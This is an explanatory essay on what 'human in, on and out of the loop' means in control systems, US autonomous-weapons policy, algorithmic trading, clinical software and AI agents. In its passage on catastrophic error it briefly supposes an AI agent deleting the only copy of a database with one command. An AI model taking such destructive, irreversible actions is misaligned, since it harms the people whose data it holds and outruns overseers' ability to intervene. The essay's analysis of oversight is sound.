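# Humans in, on and out of the loop in weapons, trading, medicine and AI agents

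## What the loop is and where a person can stand

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe a person's role in running an automated system. A person in the loop must approve an action before the system can take it. A person on the loop watches while the system acts by itself and can override it. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the system's actions as they happen. The terms appear in debates about weapons, financial markets, hospital software and AI models. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, collects examples from legislators, technology companies and scholars. The White House's 2024 framework for AI in national security, for example, forbade agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

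The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. This definition applies to individual functions rather than whole machines. An aircraft can hold its height automatically while a pilot steers around a storm, so a person may have a role in one function of a machine and none in another.

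### One turn of a control loop

A loop is a cycle in which a system senses, interprets, decides and acts, then senses the result. One example is central heating controlled by a thermostat with a target of 20 °C.

1. Sense: the thermometer reads 17 °C.
2. Interpret: the thermostat compares the reading with the target and finds the room three degrees too cold.
3. Decide: its rule is to heat whenever the room is more than half a degree below target, so it selects heating.
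4. Act: a switch starts the boiler.
5. Sense again: some minutes later the thermometer reads 18 °C, and the cycle repeats until the room reaches 20 °C and the boiler stops.

*ECE 486 Control Systems*, a set of engineering course notes from the University of Illinois, calls the thing being controlled the plant, and the rule that turns sensor signals into actions the control law. Here the room is the plant and the half-degree rule is the control law. The thermometer is the sensor, and the boiler is the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. A control loop doesn't need a computer. James Watt's governor, which he patented in 1788 to regulate the speed of steam engines, combined sensing, control and actuation in one mechanical device.

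A textbook summary from Caltech divides the basic loop into sensing, computation and actuation. Splitting computation further into interpretation and decision is useful when people are involved, because a person may leave the interpretation to a machine and make the decision, or do the reverse.

The fifth step closes the loop, because the heat changes the reading, which then changes the heat. A heater on a timer that runs from six to eight whatever the temperature is an open loop, since (in the terms of a control textbook from Pearson) the controller doesn't use a measurement of the output. "Open loop" and "out of the loop" mean different things, since a thermostat in an empty house runs a closed loop with nobody in it.

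### The same heating with a person in, on and out of the loop

The owner of the house could use a phone app to oversee the heating. With the owner in the loop, the system measures 17 °C, determines that the boiler should run, and sends a request to the phone. The boiler stays off until the owner taps "approve". With the owner on the loop, the boiler starts at once, and the phone shows the temperature and a button that shuts the boiler down. With the owner out of the loop, for example on a long flight with the phone off and nobody else at home, the boiler starts and stops by the thermostat's rule alone.

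The first two arrangements can look alike on the screen, but they have different results if the owner falls asleep and doesn't answer. The boiler stays off if the owner is in the loop, but if the owner is on the loop, it runs just as if they had agreed.

A fault shows how the three positions differ. Suppose the thermometer hangs in a draught and reads 12 °C while the rest of the room is at 22 °C. An owner in the loop can feel that the room is warm and refuse the request to start the boiler. An owner on the loop can turn the boiler off, but only after noticing that the room is overheating. If the owner is away, and so out of the loop, the boiler runs until another part of the system shuts it down or somebody comes home. In all three cases a person chose the target temperature and installed the equipment, but the labels describe only who has a say at the moment of action.

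DiNapoli reports slightly looser ordinary meanings. A person "in" the loop has some degree of direct involvement, a person "on" the loop oversees an otherwise automated process, and a person "out of" (or "off") the loop is completely absent. The stricter test for "in the loop" is whether the action can go ahead without a person's approval. This test has the advantage that an observer can apply it by looking at how the system works.

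Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the same words differently. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class supervising and monitoring automated systems as "out-of-the-loop" performance, and they include operators whose task is to accept or reject a computer's actions. The owner with the approve button is out of the loop by that usage, but in the loop under the policy labels. Human-factors researchers are describing how actively the operator takes part in the process, while the policy labels describe what the operator has the power to permit or stop.

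### From control engineering to a policy phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" was in use by 1965. In tracing its rise, DiNapoli cites Pedelty (1965), *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, a report to NASA. The report divides control systems into those that contain a human and "closed-loop systems without a human in the loop", which work to fairly constant commands. Pedelty did not explain the expression, which suggests that engineers already knew it, so this may well not be its first use.

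Pedelty also described how a person leaves the loop. Engineers get a system working with a human in it, establish what the human does to control it, and then design machinery to do the same. They can remove the human if the machinery is precise and reliable enough; otherwise the human stays, with less tedious work to do. Pedelty's example was the autopilot, which kept an aircraft steady in roll, pitch and heading while the pilot still had to watch for other aircraft, bad weather and obstructions. The machine handled routine tasks and the person handled the rest, but Pedelty expected the machine's share to grow as sensors and actuators improved.

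Two years later NASA published a whole volume under the title *Man in the Loop*, the tenth in a series on spacecraft control. In it Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, treated the person quite literally as a component. The pilot's eyes took the measurement, the pilot's hand moved the control, and without the pilot the loop did not close. Engineers could even write an equation for the pilot, of the same type as they would write for a motor. For a pilot trying to keep an error on a display near zero, Smith gave

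Y = K · e^(−jωτ) · (T_L jω + 1) / ((T_I jω + 1)(T_n jω + 1))

Here Y relates the pilot's output to the error on the display when that error oscillates at frequency ω, and j is the square root of −1. K is the gain, or how strongly the pilot responds, usually between 1 and 100. τ is the delay before any response, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. T_L represents anticipation (up to 2.5 seconds) and T_I represents smoothing (up to 20 seconds). T_n is the lag of nerves and muscles, commonly put at 0.1 seconds. The equation describes the regular part of the pilot's behaviour under steady conditions, and a separate term, the "remnant", accounts for the rest.

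Pilots adjust the gain, anticipation and smoothing without conscious effort until the aircraft is stable. Smith said this adjustment could take as much as 15 to 30 seconds, and warned that such a delay could be catastrophic in an emergency.

Early aircraft were unstable without a person at the controls, but by then the autopilot kept newer aircraft stable. Smith described the pilot's main role as that of a "systems manager". A pilot in command needed enough information to exercise judgement and a means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. To take over a loop after interrupting it, the pilot also had to be monitoring it actively. That is close to what people now call being on the loop, though Smith discussed it under "man in the loop". By contrast, engineers had developed missile control with no person in the loop. Smith wrote that they did this partly because failures were catastrophic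 and partly because they already knew how to do it.

The older phrase covered both continuous manual control and supervision. Today, a person in the loop may do nothing except say yes or no.

### Ten levels of automation

By the late 1970s, engineers had a finer scale than "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated undersea vehicles, particularly their mechanical arms and sensors. Their ten levels run from a person doing the whole job to a computer that does it and may not report back.

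| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
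| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to tell the person |

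In the strict sense, a person is in the loop at level 5. Level 6 is the closest to having a person on the loop. From level 7 upwards nobody can stop the action in time, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards and whether the computer also determines that the job needs doing. People often use "in the loop" for levels 1 to 4 as well, where the person takes the action or hands it over. But a doctor who reads a suggestion and writes the prescription is doing a different job from an operator who clicks to release an action that software has prepared.

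Engineers who worked on remote manipulators distinguished *sharing* control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from *trading* it, where one hands the task to the other. Most of the scale's ten levels describe who selects an action and who permits it, and barely cover two parties steering together. Researchers have since proposed other schemes, but the three labels are the ones that came into political use. Human Rights Watch defined all three for weapons in 2012, in a report that DiNapoli cites, and US defence policy has its own definitions, which depend on who selects the target.

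### Trading, medicine and AI agents

Outside weapons, three kinds of system raise the same question of where a person should stand.

In automated trading, software senses prices, interprets them, decides on an order to buy or sell, and sends it to a market. The next prices it receives may already reflect its own trades. The software can repeat this loop many times a second.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, recommendations or diagnoses. It might check a new prescription against the patient's record and warn of an allergy. Usually the software does the sensing and some of the interpretation, and a clinician decides and acts. This arrangement is among the lower levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

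An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent asked to repair a program reads the code, chooses a command, runs it, reads the output and chooses the next command. Its possible actions vary far more than the two available to a thermostat. One command may list the files in a folder and the next may delete them, so a person might sensibly be in the loop for some of the agent's actions and out of it for others.

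### Automation bias and catastrophic error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite other available evidence. The owner shows this bias by sitting in a warm room, seeing 12 °C on the phone and tapping "approve". A doctor shows it by prescribing penicillin because no warning appeared, even though the patient's notes record the allergy. Both had the evidence to recognise the error and the power to prevent it.

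A catastrophic error is one whose harm is irreversible or far larger than the system's ordinary losses. A single act can cause it. A launched missile does not return, and an AI agent can delete the only copy of a database with one command. In such cases, any intervention has to come before the act, or at least before its effect.

Harm can also come from many minor acts that a system repeats quickly. The total is roughly the harm per act, multiplied by the number of acts per second, multiplied by the seconds that pass before something stops them. Suppose a trading program loses $10 on each order and sends 100 orders a second. After one second it has lost $1,000, which a large firm would hardly notice. After ten minutes it has lost $600,000. A person who looked at any one order might have let it through because the loss was so small. In such cases, an intervention soon after the first act can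 still prevent most of the harm.

### Points of intervention

An intervention point is a moment when a person or safeguard can prevent, stop or reverse a harmful action. The heating system can illustrate each of the five main ones.

- Approval: a person permits or refuses a particular action before it happens, as the owner does with the request on the phone.
- Supervision: a person watches the system at work and can override it, as the owner does with the shut-down button.
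- Preset limits: people bound what the system may do before it starts. The installer might cap the target at 24 °C or the boiler's running time at six hours a day. For a trading program the bound might be a spending cap, and for a weapon a permitted area.
- Automatic stops: a safeguard halts or blocks action when a condition is met, without waiting for a person. A cut-off that shuts the boiler down when its water gets too hot is one.
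- Reversal afterwards: a person or another system undoes the action or repairs its effects. The owner can open a window and let the room cool, though the fuel is gone.

Preset limits and automatic stops often work together. Somebody chooses a spending cap in advance, and a mechanism then has to block any order that would exceed it. An automatic stop can also respond to things other than the system's own conduct, such as a failed sensor or a sudden fall in prices. Systems under any of the three labels can combine several points of control. One that needs approval for every action can also have a cut-off, while one that runs unwatched can have a cap, a cut-off and a way to undo its actions.

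## How US defence policy sorted weapons by human involvement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It doesn't use the three loop labels, but officials, campaigners and journalists often explain it in those terms, and some of them wrongly say it requires a human in the loop.

### The Air Force's drone plan

The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) used two of the labels three years before the directive. It described combat decisions with the "OODA loop", a military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and predicted that computers would complete this cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, rather than "in the loop". AI would let drones make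 combat decisions within legal and policy limits, without necessarily needing human input.

Part of the motive was to save manpower. The Air Force wanted one crew to control several aircraft, and it expected this and related changes to cut staffing on transit flights by up to 40%. It planned for a single pilot to command a swarm later, including on lethal missions. Communications were another concern, because a drone that must wait for a person's approval needs a radio link, and planners accepted that any link can fail through malfunction or enemy action. They recommended keeping crewed aircraft available in case the links were unreliable or political leaders were unwilling to use autonomous strikes.

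The planners left the decision to let a machine kill to political and military leaders, who would first have to settle when using such a machine was appropriate and who would be responsible for its mistakes. They wanted that debate soon, so that it could guide the technology. They warned that missions such as nuclear strike might become technically feasible for drones before safeguards existed. Commanders would set a drone's level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for people. Humans would monitor the operation and could override the system "instantaneously".

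That last promise is hard to reconcile with the forecast of speed. A person needs at least a few tenths of a second to react, enough time for a machine with a one-microsecond cycle to complete hundreds of thousands of cycles. An override could still stop a slow consequence of a decision, such as a drone's flight towards its target, but it would come too late to stop the decision itself.

### Two sets of definitions in one week

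On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It used all three labels to describe how weapons select targets and deliver force. Human-in-the-loop weapons can do so only on a human command, human-on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input or interaction. The organisation also counted an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop.

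Two days later Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no other country had published so detailed a policy on these weapons. The department replaced it in January 2023 with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps the same three categories:

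- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The 2012 version called it "human-supervised".

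These categories only roughly match "in", "out of" and "on" the loop, because the supervised category is a subset of the autonomous one. "Autonomous" therefore covers both "out of" and "on" the loop. Someone who reads that a navy operates autonomous weapons may assume that no one is supervising them, when the crew could be sitting at a console, ready to intervene.

The semi-autonomous category also fits "in the loop" poorly, because it depends on who selects the target. Once an operator has selected an enemy tank, the weapon may track it, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. The operator has approved the target, possibly minutes earlier, but not necessarily the shot.

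Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the missile's nose switches on and searches the area ahead. The department classes these "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. The missile may still hit something else, such as a similar ship that has sailed into the seeker's view, and the department does not require that anyone be able to call it back.

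In 2023 the department clarified the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons by defining a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. If an officer launches a missile at the six tanks beside a certain bridge, the use is semi-autonomous. If the officer launches the same missile to find and attack any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon selects its own targets and counts as autonomous. A person approved the launch in both cases, so both could be described as having a human in the loop.

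A smaller change made the line between selecting a target and identifying one less clear. The 2012 version defined target selection as the "determination" that the weapon should engage a target, while the current one defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Yet semi-autonomous weapons may also identify potential targets and point them out to the operator, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. If software presents one candidate and the operator accepts it, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The directive doesn't specify how long the operator must look at the candidate or what they must know about it.

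### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule in both versions requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither glossary defines "appropriate".

The instructions for reviewers give some idea of how broad the phrase is. Before development begins, reviewers must check that the design allows human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander who studies an area, chooses a weapon, sets its mission and orders its launch exercises judgment in planning and employment, even if the commander never sees the vehicle it hits. So a decision made well before the attack can satisfy the rule, although the loop labels describe only the moment of attack.

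Other requirements support that judgment. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and trained operators must be able to understand its display and know how to switch its functions on and off. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request more input. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that such measures would "ensure" these results. It now asks for "sufficient confidence" in them, and explains that minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The newer wording is probably more honest, since testing can't ensure how a weapon will behave in every battle.

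### Senior review and its exemptions

Unless certain exemptions apply, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military puts it into operational use. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The second approval requires evidence from tests, a completed legal review, adequate training and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon must go through the process again.

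Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and vessels with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack

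The last three exemptions apply only to materiel targets, meaning equipment. The 2012 exemption for supervised defences likewise barred the selection of "humans as targets". A missile-defence system that shot at a piloted aircraft would presumably still be attacking materiel, though it might well kill the pilot. The third exemption is new, because in 2012 a supervised system qualified only if it defended a crewed base or platform. It also isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

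The Department of Defense also removed a safeguard from its 2012 policy, which said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start selecting its own targets if it lost communications. The removal may matter little in practice, because a weapon designed to do this would have an autonomous mode and so lose its exemption from committee review. But a committee would now review a design that the 2012 policy prohibited for semi-autonomous weapons.

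The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 policy excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 revision dropped that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. Human Rights Watch criticised the Department of Defense for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. A department official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change".

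It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Either no weapon proposed in the directive's first seven years had the necessary combination of features, or officials had waived the review for those that did. More recently, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered an October report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials told the watchdog that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding doesn't show that anyone broke the directive.

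### Weapons and software outside its scope

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. A mine is about as far out of the loop as a weapon can be, since it explodes when something sets it off and nobody needs to be nearby. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to cover those systems in this directive.

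Directive 3000.09 also excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, and this exclusion has grown in importance. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by the Washington news outlet NOTUS in June 2026, described how AI models can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. It reported that such use came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that their data, reportedly out of date, labelled as a military facility. The article doesn't establish that an AI model picked out the school, but it does show how an error can enter the process before anyone uses a weapon. Software that only lists targets may lie outside the directive, and a missile that an operator then fires at a listed target would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

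### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, its radar searches for approaching objects, its computer identifies which are threats, and the gun tracks them, fires at them and checks whether it has destroyed them. The crew can stop it. In manual mode, it performs most of the same steps but fires only when a person orders it to.

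Weapons have an automatic mode because an operator may be too slow to stop an attack. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar confirms it as a threat when it is three kilometres away. The ship has ten seconds before impact. If an operator takes four seconds to understand the warning and press a button, the missile is 1,800 metres away when the gun opens fire. That may be enough. But if six missiles arrive together and the operator approves each in turn, the approvals take 24 seconds, and the ship is hit well before the operator gets to the last one. The department wrote its exemption for this kind of "time-critical or saturation" attack.

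A few variations, some of them imaginary, show how the loop labels and the directive part company.

| Use of the gun | Loop label | Directive's category | Senior review needed under the 2023 version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned with manual mode only | In | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Automatic mode, defending its own crewed ship, crew able to stop it | On | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
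| Automatic mode, defending an uncrewed vessel, remote operator able to stop it | On | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, though in 2012 it would have been |
| Automatic mode, sent to attack enemy ships, operator able to stop it | On | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Automatic mode, nobody able to stop it | Out | Autonomous | Yes |

Three of the five have a person on the loop, but the policy treats them differently. Whether a weapon needs the review depends on a combination of supervision, the kind of target, and whether the weapon is defending something. The real gun counts as autonomous even when its crew has it in manual mode, because it also has an autonomous mode.

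Supervised weapons must be designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A crew with ten seconds to act could hardly inspect each target. They could notice that the gun was firing in the wrong direction and shut it down, but that might be too late for an aircraft the gun was already aiming at.

### No requirement for a person in the loop

Neither version of the directive uses the phrase "in the loop." The department must review certain weapons before developing and fielding them, but it may approve a weapon, lethal or not, that selects and attacks targets with nobody supervising.

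In April 2013 Human Rights Watch nevertheless described the directive as requiring a person in the loop for decisions about lethal force, unless senior officials waived the rule. This reading had some basis, because in 2012 the directive exempted only semi-autonomous, defensive and non-lethal weapons from senior review. But it didn't ban other lethal autonomous weapons. They ordinarily needed approval from three officials, and a waiver allowed them to skip that review altogether.

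People inside the armed forces made the same mistake. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, an Army officer who worked on defences against small drones, said that existing policy required a person to be in the decision cycle at some point to authorise an engagement. But a supervised system that protects a base from a drone swarm fits the exemption for local defence almost exactly, so it wouldn't have needed senior review. Lawfare described similar confusion among the department's leaders, some of whom thought the review process effectively barred the development of autonomous systems.

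The misreading has persisted since the 2023 clarification. In June 2026 a Defense Department official, citing Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that an operator had always been in the loop whenever the military used autonomous capabilities. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator after activation. The official may have been describing current practice, or may have meant only that people order the attack and are responsible for it. Either claim could be true, but practice can change without a change to the directive, and a person responsible for an attack needn't have approved its target.

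### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear policy does use the phrase "in the loop". The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2024 White House framework on AI in national security restated the commitment as a prohibition on agencies. The commitment covers more than the launch order, since "informing" a decision would include warning the president of an attack, and "executing" one would include the steps crews take to carry it out.

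The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This requirement comes close to the strict meaning of "in the loop".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, including the 2024 framework. The public part of the new memorandum has no nuclear rule to replace the one in the framework. Trump also ordered a classified annex, whose contents are unknown. The rescission doesn't repeal the act of Congress, and it isn't evidence that the administration wants to automate nuclear launch.

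### The revision of 2026

In the same memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

Under the memorandum, the update must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's policy of faster AI adoption with fewer "unnecessary barriers". The same policy requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition doesn't require a person to approve an action beforehand. A person on the loop could meet it, and perhaps someone who examines the outcome later and corrects the system before its next mission could too.

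Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego, 2026). He worried that a hurried revision might speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force. These positions are closer than they look. Wanting reliable weapons gives the military good reason to test them, but that alone doesn't determine how much a person must know before a weapon attacks.

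The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. According to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Bloomberg examined the internal document in June and found that AI was to have a larger role in future. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) gives more of the wording, but the account is second-hand and Sputnik has an interest in the story. It describes current rules under which humans initiate actions, and possible later systems in which AI would initiate them under human control. If the account is accurate, US doctrine now includes the possibility of the same move from "in" to "on" the loop that Air Force planners forecast in 2009.

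On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons and bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Officials intend to ask Congress for new authorities, but according to their memo, Hegseth can delegate existing ones if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

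### The Senate's draft rules

The department can change its directive whenever it wants, but a law would be harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would write some of the directive's testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

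The senators' bill would extend the judgment requirement to the planning of attacks, which would cover software that the directive leaves out. But the bill borrows the directive's vaguest phrase, and NOTUS noted that it doesn't explain what the judgment would consist of. A commander who read an AI-generated plan for thirty seconds and one who spent an hour checking its targets could both claim to have complied. The requirement to report incidents might prove stronger, since Congress would at least learn how the weapons had failed.

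### The dispute with Anthropic

The terms also mattered in a February 2026 contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It described the latter as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets.

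Anthropic's description combines a loop label with the directive's test, so it covers fewer weapons than the directive's "autonomous" category. A Phalanx supervised by its crew selects and engages targets, but it doesn't take humans out of the loop entirely. Read literally, the company's exception did not cover supervised weapons.

The company also could not get the same protection by relying on existing policy. Directive 3000.09 allows the department to approve an unsupervised weapon, so a promise to follow the directive is weaker than a promise not to use Claude in one. If the directive had required a human operator to be in the loop at all times, as the official told NOTUS four months later that it did, the exception would not have restricted the Pentagon's operations. The department could still have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits on military operations.

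That second objection is prominent in NSPM-11. The White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also ordered them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic. By September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

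Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favoured updating the directive's definitions over replacing them. The dispute supports the claim that the term lacks an agreed meaning, but definitions alone would not have resolved the dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about who should set the limits.

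### Negotiations at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that dozens of countries want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". That standard differs from the US policy's "appropriate levels of human judgment", though neither phrase has an agreed threshold. Control suggests that a person can affect what the weapon does, while judgment can end once the weapon is launched.

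In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that negotiators had removed from the draft UN rules a requirement that a human check each target before a strike. The headline, *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), attributes the weaker text to the United States and Russia. The requirement would have put a person in the loop in the strict sense, and the Phalanx's automatic mode could not have met it. It would also have gone beyond anything US policy has required of conventional weapons since 2012.

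## Where one turn of the loop begins and ends

A fighter pilot who fires an AMRAAM, the US Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile, is in the loop for the launch but not for the end of the flight. The pilot finds another aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies towards the aircraft, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and computes a course to hit it. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card from the King's Centre for Military Ethics for British defence project teams, uses this missile to show that "in the loop" is ambiguous, because whether a person is in the loop depends on whether one counts the decision to launch or only the guidance.

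On a long-range shot, according to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, the missile first steers by inertial guidance, which tracks its position from its own movements, and receives updates about the target from the launching aircraft. It guides itself once the target is within range of its own radar. Suppose the flight takes 40 seconds and the missile's radar takes over for the last 15. During the first 25 seconds, the pilot is on the loop only if they can use the link to redirect the missile or call off the attack. Sending updates isn't enough, because a computer could do that while the pilot looks elsewhere. The pilot may also be busy, since the design lets them fire at several targets and then take evasive action.

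Where to draw the boundary depends on which error one is worried about. A pilot might mistake an airliner for a bomber at launch, when a person is in the loop. In the last 15 seconds, when nobody is in the loop, the missile's radar might also pick up a different aircraft from the one the pilot chose.

This problem is much older than modern AI. In 1945, the US Navy attacked ships with the Bat, a glide bomb that steered itself by radar after a person released it. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, included the Bat in its history of munitions that finish an attack by themselves.

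### From a trading strategy to a trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 600,000 shares in a company. One order of that size would push the price up, so the fund's broker uses an algorithm to spread the purchase over the day. Traders call the whole instruction the parent order, and the small orders the algorithm makes from it are child orders. The quantities and times below are illustrative.

1. Strategy approval: the broker's managers and risk staff test the algorithm and approve it for use. This takes weeks, and they finish long before anyone mentions this company's shares.
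2. Parent order: a trader enters the quantity, the highest acceptable price and the finishing time, and presses "send". This takes a minute or two.
3. Child orders: the algorithm splits the purchase into 3,000 orders of 200 shares and sends them over six hours, or one every 7.2 seconds on average.
4. Execution: the exchange's computer matches a child order with someone's offer to sell, often in less than a thousandth of a second.

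The trader is in the loop for the parent order. While the algorithm works through it, the trader is on the loop, as long as they are watching and can cancel the rest. If they need 15 seconds to notice a problem and cancel, about two more child orders will go out. The trader is out of the loop for any single execution, because nobody could react between a child order reaching the exchange and being matched.

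Different errors are visible at different steps. If the trader types 600,000 instead of 60,000, every child order is still for 200 shares and looks normal. Someone approving the child orders one at a time could approve all 3,000 without noticing the mistake. But if the algorithm has a fault and sends every child order twice, the trader could not have seen the fault when approving the parent order, which was correct.

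A firm that trades at high speed with its own money may have no parent order. Its software generates orders directly from the prices it receives, perhaps thousands a second, and the last human approval may have come when someone switched the strategy on that morning. In that case, the firm could truthfully say that a person approves every strategy, even though nobody approves any of the individual trades.

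### From a patient's record to a dose

Digoxin is a heart drug that is more dangerous to patients with low potassium. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, one example is software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. In a hospital the steps might go like this, with rough times:

| Step | Who acts | Time |
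|---|---|---|
| Choosing which potassium levels count as low | Laboratory staff or clinicians | Months earlier |
| Blood test | A nurse takes the sample and a laboratory measures it | About an hour |
| Alert | Software compares the result with the chosen range | Under a second |
| Order | A doctor reads the alert, then changes or confirms the prescription | Seconds to minutes |
| Dispensing | A pharmacist checks the order and releases the drug | Minutes to hours |
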